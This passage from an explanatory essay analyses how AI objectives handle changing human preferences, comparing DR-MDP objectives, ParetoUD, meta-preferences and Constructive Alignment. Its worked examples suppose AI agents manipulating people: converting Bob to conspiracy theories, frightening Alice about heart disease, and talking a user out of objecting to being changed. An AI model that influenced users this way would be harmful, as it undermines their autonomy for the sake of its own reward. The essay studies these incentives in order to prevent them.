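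The veto also depends on what the agent could do, even if it never does it, so a more capable agent may have to do less. Suppose Taylor's assistant became persuasive enough to turn Taylor into a hermit who would rather stay stuck than take either career. The hermit would then be a reachable self with a veto, so the assistant could no longer recommend cooking or teaching.

### Ways to loosen the veto

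Caps on influence like those of Kanwal and Tran would be looser, but they don't require each self's approval. Developers could instead keep the vote and let each self lose up to a fixed number of points. That would permit slightly annoying reminders, but it would also bring back the problem of scale, because a loss of five points may be trivial for one self and serious for another.

A majority vote among the person's possible selves would not require putting their scores on a common scale, but the agent could win the vote by gaining the ability to create more selves who approve. Weighting each vote by how likely that self is to exist would reduce the influence of unlikely selves, but the agent can change those probabilities too.

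A narrower rule would count only the selves that could arise under the proposed policy or under inaction. Taylor's hermit would lose his veto, because neither career nor inaction produces him. The rule would still protect Bob against lock-in, because inaction would bring back the natural self who objects to it.

However, this narrower rule would reward an agent for preventing objections from forming. Under ParetoUD, the unhappy poet Derek would become can veto a push into poetry because he is reachable. Under the narrower rule, an assistant could avoid that veto by pushing Derek into poetry and keeping him too distracted to notice that he hated it, so that the unhappy poet never exists.

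## Can preferences about preference change settle which influence is acceptable?

ParetoUD lets an assistant frighten Charlie into drinking more water without asking whether he would rather be calm or anxious. His answer would be a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have or how they should change. If people have such preferences, perhaps an agent could follow them, and its developers would not have to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable.

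### Wanting to want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made this idea famous in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Sider explains Frankfurt's terms in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire. A person's will is the desire that actually moves her to act. She has a second-order volition if she wants a particular desire to be her will.

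A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving for a drug in order to understand it, but not want to act on it. He has a second-order desire for the craving but no second-order volition, which would require wanting the craving to make him take the drug. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. Frankfurt calls someone a wanton if he doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

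Jeffrey (1974), in *Preference among Preferences*, fitted preferences about preferences into decision theory. A smoker can prefer smoking to abstaining and also prefer that she preferred abstaining. In Jeffrey's theory people rank propositions, and "I prefer abstaining" is a proposition, so she can rank it alongside "I smoke". Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, proposed ranking whole preference rankings. Someone could then rank a vegetarian's tastes above her own but keep eating meat because she still has her own tastes.

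George (2001), in *Preference Pollution*, applied the idea of preferences about preferences to markets, which can leave people with tastes they would rather not have. A smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes still gets what she wants when she buys them, so her purchase doesn't reveal that wish. Clicks likewise don't reveal whether people want to have the preferences they act on.

### Scoring the change itself

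A basic DR-MDP can express meta-preferences only indirectly. Its reward functions R_θ(s, a, s′) score an action and its outside results, but not the person's next preference state. Suppose a conspiracy video converts natural Bob only half the time. He has to give the video the same score whether or not it converts him, so he can't express that he would tolerate a silly video but hate being converted by it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that it would ease if the outside state s contained enough information to infer θ. They suggest letting reward functions score changes from one reward function to another.

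They don't develop that suggestion, so the formula and calculations that follow are an original illustration and not results from their paper. Let M_θ(θ_t, θ_{t+1}) be the score that the person in state θ gives to a move from θ_t to θ_{t+1}. Added to the real-time objective, it gives

U(ξ) = Σ [ R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + M_θt(θ_t, θ_{t+1}) ], summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1.

A designer could already have added a penalty for change to U(ξ), but it would have reflected the designer's opinion of the change, whereas M is supposed to reflect Bob's.

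Without M, showing Bob conspiracy theories at every one of H steps beats doing nothing by 90H − 200 points.

If natural Bob assigns a one-off penalty to his conversion, the penalty must exceed 70 points to protect him over three steps, 700 over ten and 8,800 over a hundred. A penalty that works in a short test can therefore fail in a long deployment. If natural Bob may raise the penalty for longer horizons, influenced Bob can raise his own scores in response, and their endless bidding starts again.

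A penalty of 90 points for every step Bob spends as a conspiracy theorist would remove the incentive to influence him at any horizon, because each of those steps would then yield no more reward than inaction. But influenced Bob would never impose that penalty, so the designer would have to decide that natural Bob's opinion of the change still counts after Bob's preferences have changed.

It is simpler to prohibit any policy from turning natural Bob into influenced Bob. The horizon then doesn't matter, and nobody has to compare the two Bobs' scores. But a general ban on changing preferences, like the constrained real-time objective, would block tiny effects as well as changes that people want.

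Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch while a personal-trainer program decides whether to nudge her to work out. Tired Diana doesn't want the nudge. Once energised, she wants the program to nudge her even when she is tired. Her scores and transitions are the same as Bob's, so a ban that protects him also stops the program from nudging her.

Meta-preferences could distinguish the two cases. Tired Diana may hate the nudge but still wish she were someone who welcomed it, or she may simply want to be left alone. If she wishes she welcomed it, she would give a positive score to becoming energised, whereas natural Bob penalises the equivalent change in himself. Inaction beats nudging by 20 points over two steps on the real-time objective, so any score above 20 would make nudging the better choice. The original model cannot record which of the two Diana wants,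 and this is the best argument for adding M.

Developers would still need a way to get the scores. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often assemble their preferences while answering a question. In a classic experiment, people viewed a medical treatment more favourably when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent mortality rate. Most people have probably thought less about what they would like to want than about medical treatment. Bob might say yes to "Would you like to be more open to new ideas?" and no to "May this program change what you believe?", so a developer could influence his answer by choosing the question.

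### The regress

An agent can influence meta-preferences too. Suppose natural Bob assigns a penalty of 1,000 points to being converted in a ten-step run. Converting him at once then earns 800 − 1,000 = −200, against 100 for inaction, so the agent leaves him alone. Now suppose the agent can first spend one step chatting with him about how healthy it is to let one's views evolve. He scores the chat at 0, and afterwards he no longer minds being converted. The agent then earns 700 from the remaining nine steps of conspiracy theories, without the penalty.

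To prevent this, Bob would need a further preference, worth more than 600 points, against losing his objection. The agent would then have a reason to change that preference too, and so on for each higher-level preference.

The notation can already express meta-preferences. Bob's are part of his preference state θ, and when the chat moves him from one θ to another, M can score that move like any other, so one function covers every level. But that function doesn't determine whose M should apply once Bob has changed, which is the question meta-preferences were meant to answer.

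Gary Watson raised a related objection to Frankfurt in *Free Agency* (1975). He argued that a second-order desire is still only a desire. If the addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, a desire about which of these should win adds another desire to the conflict. It doesn't have authority over the other two just because it is about them. A third-order desire wouldn't help, for the same reason.

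The objection matters in practice because some meta-preferences are worse than the desires they oppose. A gay teenager raised to be ashamed may wish he were attracted to girls. An agent that deferred to this second-order desire would try to help him change, even though the wish to change is what needs questioning.

Watson thought that people have values as well as desires, and that values are mostly judgements about what is worth doing. Alice's resolution fits this description. She judged that she ought to eat better, and may have had no opinion about her cravings themselves. But an agent that served her values would face the same difficulty, because it could change her values too.

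### Where the regress might stop

Frankfurt answered that a person can stop the regress by identifying with one of her desires. In 1971 he held that if she commits herself decisively to that desire, no question about higher levels of desire remains. He developed this in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987) by comparing her to someone checking a sum. The checker could go on forever, but it isn't arbitrary to stop once she is confident that another check would give the same answer.

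This is a reasonable description of how people make up their minds, but it has a serious gap as a test for an AI agent, because it treats commitment as a sign of the person's own judgement, whatever produced it. Influenced Bob may be as wholehearted as anyone. An agent that has to secure commitment will look for ways to produce it, and may find it easier to remove the person's doubts than to answer them.

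Frankfurt suggests a stricter test when he says that a person may feel the lack of a free will even when his will matches his second-order volitions, if he is aware that the match is "not his own doing but only a happy chance" (quoted in Pomona College course notes). Suppose an assistant quietly steered Alice until she craved only salad. She would have the will she wanted without having done anything to bring it about. An assistant that helped her carry out her own plan would satisfy this test better, though it is hard to say how much help an adult can accept before the result stops being her own doing.

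Another reply is to look for a stable point of reflection. The agent would ask Alice what she wants, then whether she is content to want it, and go on until her answers stopped changing. That assumes that her answers settle, that they would settle in the same place whoever asked and in whatever order, and that the agent doesn't steer the conversation. Even without steering, there may be several stable points. If natural Bob wants to stay as he is and influenced Bob does too, both are at rest, and reflection leaves each where it found him. (Some philosophers appeal to the preferences a person would have under ideal reflection, which requires someone to define the ideal.)

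Developers could instead fix the meta-preferences that the person has at the start. If the M of Bob's initial state applies throughout, the agent gains nothing from the chat about evolving views, because the 1,000-point penalty still applies. This is more flexible than fixing all his initial preferences, because it still allows the changes that the person accepts at the start. For example, Alice could say on the first day that she is happy to discover new cuisines but doesn't want the assistant to talk her out of caring about her health.

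The drawback is that her first-day views about change become permanent, including those she never thought through. Someone brought up to believe that doubt is a sin might forbid every conversation that could lead her to doubt. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when he signs up, fixing his meta-preferences may amount to lock-in. The reply depends on the assumption that people's views about change are more trustworthy, or at least more durable, than their other preferences.

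According to Carroll and colleagues, George replied to the regress that most preference changes are first-order, and that we can still judge welfare when second-order preferences change, as long as they don't change in tandem with first-order ones. This is plausible for advertising. A cigarette advertisement can make someone want to smoke while she still wishes she didn't want to, and the company makes its sale whether or not that wish changes.

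George's reply is less plausible for an agent whose objective includes M. That agent loses points when a person dislikes her new tastes, so it has a reason to change both her tastes and her opinion of them, which the reply rules out. Conspiracy theories may change both even when the objective omits M, since they tend to give believers a low opinion of nonbelievers.

The remaining reply is to judge the process of change instead of looking for the right level. One might accept changes that come from evidence, argument or practice, and reject those that come from lies, threats or exhaustion. M would then also depend on the action, as M_θ(θ_t, a_t, θ_{t+1}), so Alice could score being persuaded differently from being worn down, even if both left her with the same preferences.

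This seems the most promising of the four, because a change can fail the test even if the changed person is delighted with it. But it assumes an account of good and bad processes that doesn't depend on the preferences of the people who went through them. Lying is easier to classify than the behavior of an agent that tells Alice only the truth, but chooses from a thousand true things the ten most likely to change her mind. People also disagree about religious conversion, hypnosis and falling in love. If the developers let Alice decide which processes are good, the agent can influence her decision. If they decide for her, her meta-preferences no longer settle which influence is acceptable.

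### People who choose their preferences

Economists have also modelled people as choosing their own preferences. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2019), Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues suppose that a person adopts the outlook she expects to serve her best. When she considers a new outlook, she judges the future partly by that outlook and partly by her present one. A trait they call mindset flexibility determines how much weight each gets.

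A simplified version with Bob's scores shows how this works. Let λ be the weight that natural Bob gives to the outlook he would have later. Staying as he is earns 10 a step by either standard. Life as a conspiracy theorist earns −100 by his present outlook and 100 by the later one, which makes

−100(1 − λ) + 100λ = 200λ − 100.

Ignoring the penalty for the first step, Bob chooses to become a conspiracy theorist if λ is above 0.55 and to stay as he is if it's lower.

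A change is not necessarily acceptable just because the person would have chosen it in this way. That choice depends on λ, and the model gives no reason to think that a flexible Bob is wiser than a rigid one. The chat about letting one's views evolve might work by raising λ. An agent could also leave λ alone and change what the person expects. If Alice's assistant is going to order burgers whatever she says, she would do well to adopt an outlook on which she enjoys burgers, and she would have chosen that outlook herself.

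The theory is meant to describe how people change, not to determine which changes are good. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues wrote that it was unclear what such theories imply about how an agent should make decisions, and that they knew of no tests of this one.

### Constructive Alignment

In Kanwal and Tran's Constructive Alignment, meta-preferences instead restrict which policies the system may use to raise its estimate of the person's true well-being, which nobody can observe directly. There are five restrictions, including the caps on influence.

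Inner coherence limits conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, from passing wants to lasting values. D_coh measures the disagreement between layers at each step, for example by comparing the choices that each layer would favour. A policy is admissible only if

Σ γ^t D_coh(θ_t, s_t) ≤ ε_coh,

where s_t here covers both her situation and her beliefs, γ can give less weight to later conflict, and ε_coh is the amount of conflict allowed.

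Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied the person is with the run when she judges it from her final preference state. Epistemic integrity requires that the expected error in each factual belief that shapes her preferences doesn't grow from one step to the next. This requirement doesn't cover moral disagreement. To support it, Kanwal and Tran cite their earlier finding that students' preferences about education can rest on mistaken folk theories and change when someone corrects the mistake.

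The fifth, empowerment under uncertainty, has no formula of its own. The idea is that the less confident the system is about what a person wants, the more it should favour keeping her options open.

The table applies all five to the assistant that soothed Alice's worries about her health.

| Meta-preference | Would it stop the assistant? |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Probably not, since the conflict ends when she stops worrying |
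| Reflective endorsement | No, because she is content at the end |
| Bounded influence | Only if the caps are tight enough |
| Epistemic integrity | Yes if it misled her about the risks, no if she has just stopped minding them |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Unclear without a formula |

Inner coherence could even count in the assistant's favour, because soothing Alice brings her appetite and her values into agreement, while reminding her of her resolution every evening keeps them at odds. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as the final-preference objective, because the agent may have shaped the self who looks back. If the assistant told no lies, the caps provide most of the protection.

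Unlike Frankfurt's, these meta-preferences needn't belong to the person. They are rules about how a system may change people, and Alice might not agree with them. This avoids the regress, because a system can't loosen the rules by changing her opinion of them. But it also lets designers decide what she might have decided herself. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their five meta-preferences are normative choices, which they want to make explicit, and describe them as one possible set that is "not uniquely correct". They also suggest that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a program with slight, temporary effects could use a simpler model.

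The paper proposes Constructive Alignment but proves nothing about it. It doesn't show that the constraints prevent manipulation or that a policy satisfying all of them always exists, and in some cases none may. The epistemic integrity constraint compares Bob's errors with his errors one step earlier, not with what they would have been without the system. So if a friend is misleading him faster than any system could correct, every policy violates the constraint.

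A system can also break the rules by doing nothing, even though doing nothing always passes the test of unambiguous desirability. Kanwal and Tran describe ε_coh as a limit on the conflict that a system may induce, but their formula adds up all the conflict in the run, whatever its source. An unwilling addict's conflict could exceed the limit before the system had done anything. As written, the constraint might require the system to end his conflict, and either helping him lose the craving or helping him stop minding it would satisfy the constraint.

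## Can any objective avoid bad influence without a value judgement?

Kanwal and Tran present their rules as normative choices. A developer might prefer an objective that works for any DR-MDP without requiring a judgement about which of a person's preference states should carry more authority. Carroll and colleagues doubt that such an objective exists, and they argue this using two stories with the same mathematical form.

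### Two stories with the same numbers

One story is about Bob, and the other is about Diana, who rejects her trainer program's nudges when she is tired but welcomes them once she is energised.

| Action | Natural Bob, or tired Diana | Influenced Bob, or energised Diana | Next preference state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 | natural, or tired |
| Show conspiracy theories, or nudge | −100 | 100 | influenced, or energised |

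Many people would nudge Diana but would not show Bob conspiracy theories. If they are right, a rule whose only inputs are the states, actions, probabilities and scores must get one case wrong. Those inputs are the same in both cases, apart from the names, so the rule must recommend both interventions or neither. Over three steps, the real-time objective recommends both, while ParetoUD, which gives every self a veto, recommends neither.

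Carroll and colleagues also imagine a single model in which chance decides at the start whether the agent faces Bob or Diana. They claim that any choice of U(ξ) then leads to wrong behaviour with one of them. This claim is too strong, because U(ξ) can refer to specific preference states. It could use natural Bob's scores with Bob and energised Diana's with Diana. Carroll and colleagues accept that designers can hand-pick such an objective for simple examples. But the designer would then be making the value judgement herself, and she would have to make another for every hobby, holiday and political party that a social media feed might steer people towards.

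The argument also depends on the judgement that nudging Diana is right, which Carroll and colleagues accept only for the sake of argument. They warn that nudging her may be paternalistic, and they rate leaving her on the couch as roughly acceptable. If inaction is acceptable in both stories, the argument does not refute a rule that always recommends inaction.

A rule that protects Bob by always choosing inaction fails in a different story with the same numbers. Suppose a man with diabetes is confused from low blood sugar and angrily refuses the juice that a care robot offers him. While confused, he scores the juice at −100 and being left alone at 10. When clear-headed, he scores the juice at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when he is confused. Hardly anyone would want the robot to do nothing, as the rule requires.

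### Would a fuller description tell them apart?

One objection is that people judge these cases by facts missing from the numbers. Conspiracy theories are false, exercise is healthy, and low blood sugar impairs judgement. If such facts matter, they belong in the model, and the identical tables show only that the descriptions are incomplete.

Carroll and colleagues reply mainly on practical grounds. Developers can't collect every relevant fact, and questioning people in each state could plausibly produce the same scores in cases that call for opposite treatment. Without a common scale for different selves and people, this could happen even if every score were accurate.

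Another reply is that choosing what to add is itself a value judgement. A variable for whether the person's beliefs are true would distinguish influenced Bob from energised Diana, but it would have no effect until the objective gave less weight to a self with false beliefs. That rule seems right for Bob, but less so for a patient who is too hopeful about her prognosis and wants to spend her last months travelling.

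This shows that facts alone don't determine an objective, which is also true of an ordinary MDP, since somebody has to supply its reward function. It doesn't show that the value judgement is arbitrary or even controversial. Medicine, for example, has public standards for a similar problem. Kanwal and Tran note that bioethicists distinguish autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or pathology by assessing the patient's capacity to decide. A similar standard would probably let the robot insist on the juice, but tired Diana's refusal would stand, since being tired isn't a loss of capacity. Adopting such a standard is still a value judgement, but many people share it and can inspect it.

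Some of the added facts could be the person's own opinions. For example, Diana might say when she signs up that she wants nudges on evenings when she is tired. The designer's only value judgement is then to honour what she said, although an agent can influence such meta-preferences too.

### Choosing one preference state as correct

The privileged objective makes the value judgement explicit. Designers pick one preference state θ* as the correct judge and use its scores throughout:

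U_PR(ξ) = Σ R_θ*(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1.

The chosen state might be one the person has been in, such as natural Bob. It might be a corrected version of the person, which researchers try to infer by removing the effects of known biases from the person's choices. Or it might be an idealised version. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) describes what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Nobody can ask an idealised Alice for her scores, so someone would have to estimate them.

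Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with this objective if designers choose θ* well. But even a good choice doesn't ensure that the person's preferences will come to resemble θ*. Derek is the simplest example. If the designers privilege the Derek who longs to be a poet, the assistant pushes him into poetry, and he comes to hate it.

Using an idealised judge has the same problem. Suppose the designers use the preferences of a calm, well-informed Alice, who scores each healthy dinner at 5 and each fast-food dinner at 0. Without interference, the real Alice eats healthily on half of thirty evenings, for 75 points. If the assistant frightens her with exaggerated stories about heart disease, she eats healthily every evening, for 150. Even if the ideal Alice scores the frightening itself at −50, the total is 100, so the assistant still scores higher by frightening her. This leaves the real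 Alice less calm and less well informed, because the objective scores her dinners by the ideal Alice's preferences without rewarding her for being like the ideal Alice.

Developers may also end up with a privileged objective by accident. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when a training method pools feedback from many people in different states of mind without telling them apart, the result can be thought of as the reward function of a single θ* that may match no one. They cite a finding by Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) that RLHF, under certain assumptions, combines different users' preferences by Borda count, a voting method that gives an option a point for each option ranked below it. Borda count is at least a recognisable way to weigh people's preferences, but the developers didn't choose it for its merits.

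### The eight objectives side by side

The table shows which actions are optimal under each objective over several steps in four of the examples from Carroll and colleagues. At the start, Bob is in his natural state, Derek wants to be a poet, the reader trusts her news feed, and Diana is tired.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | News reader | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Convert him | Leave him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step | Nudge her |
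| Final-preference | Convert him | Push him into poetry until the last step | News | Nudge her |
| Initial-preference | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Clickbait | Leave her alone |
| Natural-shift | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Clickbait | Leave her alone |
| Constrained real-time | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News | Leave her alone |
| Myopic | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Clickbait while she trusts the feed | Leave her alone |
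| Privileged | Convert him only if θ* is influenced Bob | Push him only if θ* is the would-be poet | Clickbait if θ* is the trusting reader, otherwise news | Nudge her only if θ* is energised Diana |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News | Leave her alone |

Apart from the privileged objective, every objective that leads the agent to nudge Diana also leads it to convert Bob, because the two cases have identical numbers. The privileged objective can give different results because designers choose θ* separately in each case.

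The final-preference objective judges Derek's whole life by the preferences he holds at the end, but the result is worse for him than one might expect. An agent following this objective keeps him in poetry until the last step and then stops encouraging him. He ends up wanting to be a poet again, so he approves of the years he hated.

Carroll and colleagues marked each policy as desirable, undesirable or hard to assess. They stress that these are their own judgements and that readers may disagree. When several policies are optimal under an objective, they list the one that seems least desirable, so an entry may show a policy that the objective permits but does not require.

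The constrained real-time objective and ParetoUD get no bad marks in these four examples. The complaint against them is that they are too cautious, but the marks barely reflect this because doing nothing counts as at least roughly acceptable in every example. Both would have looked much worse if the examples had included the man with low blood sugar.

### Judgements in the neutral-looking parts

ParetoUD's recommendation depends on what the designers count as inaction, even though it seems the most neutral of the eight objectives because it favors no self's preferences. In the clickbait example, the designers count showing ordinary news as inaction. If the feed showed clickbait by default, clickbait would count as inaction instead. ParetoUD would then reject any policy that included news, because the trusting reader prefers clickbait at every step, and would recommend clickbait throughout.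 The natural-shift objective's recommendation would change in the opposite direction. Under the new baseline, the reader is disillusioned from step 1 onward, so the objective would recommend clickbait once and then news.

Designers also have to decide what counts as a change of preference state. Carroll and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious whether Diana's preferences change when she gets tired. If the designers treat tiredness as a passing condition, like hunger, they may ignore her refusal and use energised Diana's scores throughout, which makes nudging optimal. If they treat the refusal as a view about how to spend her evening, tired Diana and energised Diana disagree, and the case is ambiguous. They could likewise treat Bob's conversion as a false belief and score each exposure as he would if he knew the truth. In both cases they would have made the value judgement before choosing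 an objective.

Whether and how to compare selves is also a value judgement. Adding their scores assumes a common scale. ParetoUD doesn't compare them, but it in effect treats every loss as decisive, because a self who would lose one point can block a policy that gains another self a thousand. Even starting from what people report wanting is a normative stance, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge about their own reward functions.

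### Which changes are legitimate?

One can also ask whether the change itself was legitimate, instead of which self should judge it. Nora Ammann raises this question in *The Problem of Legitimate Value Change*. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites her work for the point that people can change their values voluntarily. For example, someone may practise an art to appreciate it better. An assistant that helped them practise would change their preferences, but it would be helping with a change they had chosen.

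This is hard to represent in a DR-MDP, which doesn't record whether the person understood what was happening, could have stopped it or had set out to change. People would ask about these things when deciding whether Bob's conversion or Diana's workout was a legitimate change, but without them the two look the same in the model.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues separate preference changes that better information can explain from those it can't. In the first case, an assistant can aim for what the person would want if she were informed, and some researchers hope to extend this to what she would want after more reflection. But preferences also drift, people take up new ways of life, and people with few options learn to want little. For example, a woman who has never been allowed to work may say that she doesn't want a job. After changes like these, the later preferences are no better informed than the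 earlier ones, so an assistant can't choose between them on that basis.

Designers would then need a test of legitimacy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree with the DR-MDP paper, which shares an author with theirs, that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. The idea still helps designers decide what to find out about a change, but not yet how to weigh what they find.

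### Standards other than preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should be held to standards for its task and role, and to an ideal of a good assistant, instead of to one person's preferences. They accept that a learned reward function may be good enough for bounded tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people can usually say how they weigh cost against quality, but they object to extending it to a person's whole life.

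Standards for each role could treat Bob and Diana differently even though their numbers are identical. A trainer's job includes encouraging reluctant clients, within limits that clients understand when they sign up, but a news service's job doesn't include converting readers to conspiracy theories to make them easier to please. People judge human professionals this way too. However, somebody still has to write the standards, and they give less guidance for a general assistant that acts as a trainer, a news service and a confidant on the same day.

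*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), a workshop paper, goes further and argues against aligning AI to aggregated human preferences. It proposes competence as the objective, within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Those limits would stop the system from telling Bob falsehoods and would still let the trainer nudge Diana. But they would do little to protect Alice if her assistant talked her out of her worries using only true statements.

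### Counterexamples and theorems

The case against a neutral objective consists mostly of counterexamples. Carroll and colleagues examine eight objectives and, for each, find an example in which it either causes influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be useful. But there are infinitely many ways to define U(ξ), and one they did not examine might do better, so they conclude only that a straightforward solution "may not exist".

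*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) gives an example of a more general result, though for the separate problem of combining several people's fixed preferences. It considers methods that fit one reward function to everyone's choices by minimising a loss, a measure of how badly the function predicts those choices. If the loss is strictly convex, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at zero, the method can violate Pareto optimality, roughly the requirement to respect any preference that everyone shares. This can happen with only three people, even if the reward function can be a polynomial of any fixed degree. The theorem therefore rules out a whole class of methods, including those that use the Bradley–Terry loss and others that nobody has tried.

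As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparable theorem for changeable preferences or a rebuttal of the argument about Bob and Diana. That argument does yield a small impossibility result. No rule that ignores names and takes only the DR-MDP as input can both leave Bob alone and give the confused man his juice. But this result relies on verdicts about two particular cases, whereas a general theorem would start from conditions that seem reasonable in every case. It also doesn't apply to rules that use more information than a DR-MDP contains. Kanwal and Tran go too far when they write that the caution of ParetoUD "collapses alignment into triviality", because Taylor, who is stuck between two careers, gets real help under it.

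### What designers can do

Developers who ignore changes in preferences still make a value judgement. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), current methods for fine-tuning language models still treat preferences as homogeneous and static. Carroll and colleagues compare ignoring preference change to trying to make a decision system fair by withholding data on race or sex, which doesn't stop the system from treating groups differently. A system trained on a fixed reward function still changes people, and its developers have chosen whose scores count.

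Designers can find out which of their judgements matter by varying them. They could recompute the recommended policy with another baseline, with tiredness counted as part of the preference state and then left out, and with one self's scores doubled. They then need to defend only the judgements that change the policy. The small examples can also serve as a quick first test. An objective that converts Bob in a model with two preference states is unlikely to be safe in a model with millions, although passing the test proves little.

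Carroll and colleagues expect standard reinforcement learning or existing methods to handle most of the eight objectives. They think the final-preference objective and ParetoUD are probably the hardest to optimise, so ParetoUD may be difficult to use even though it protects every self.

For a narrow product, designers can often avoid a general answer. The makers of Diana's trainer could ask new users, at a calm moment, whether it may nudge them when they are tired, how often, and what should make it stop. They could limit it to exercise and let users revise their answers, with changes taking effect after a delay so that one bad evening doesn't cancel the plan. Each of these choices is a value judgement, but a modest one that users can see and reject. It also matters who makes these judgements, because a company that earned money from every workout would have a reason to treat the energised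 Diana's preferences as her real ones.
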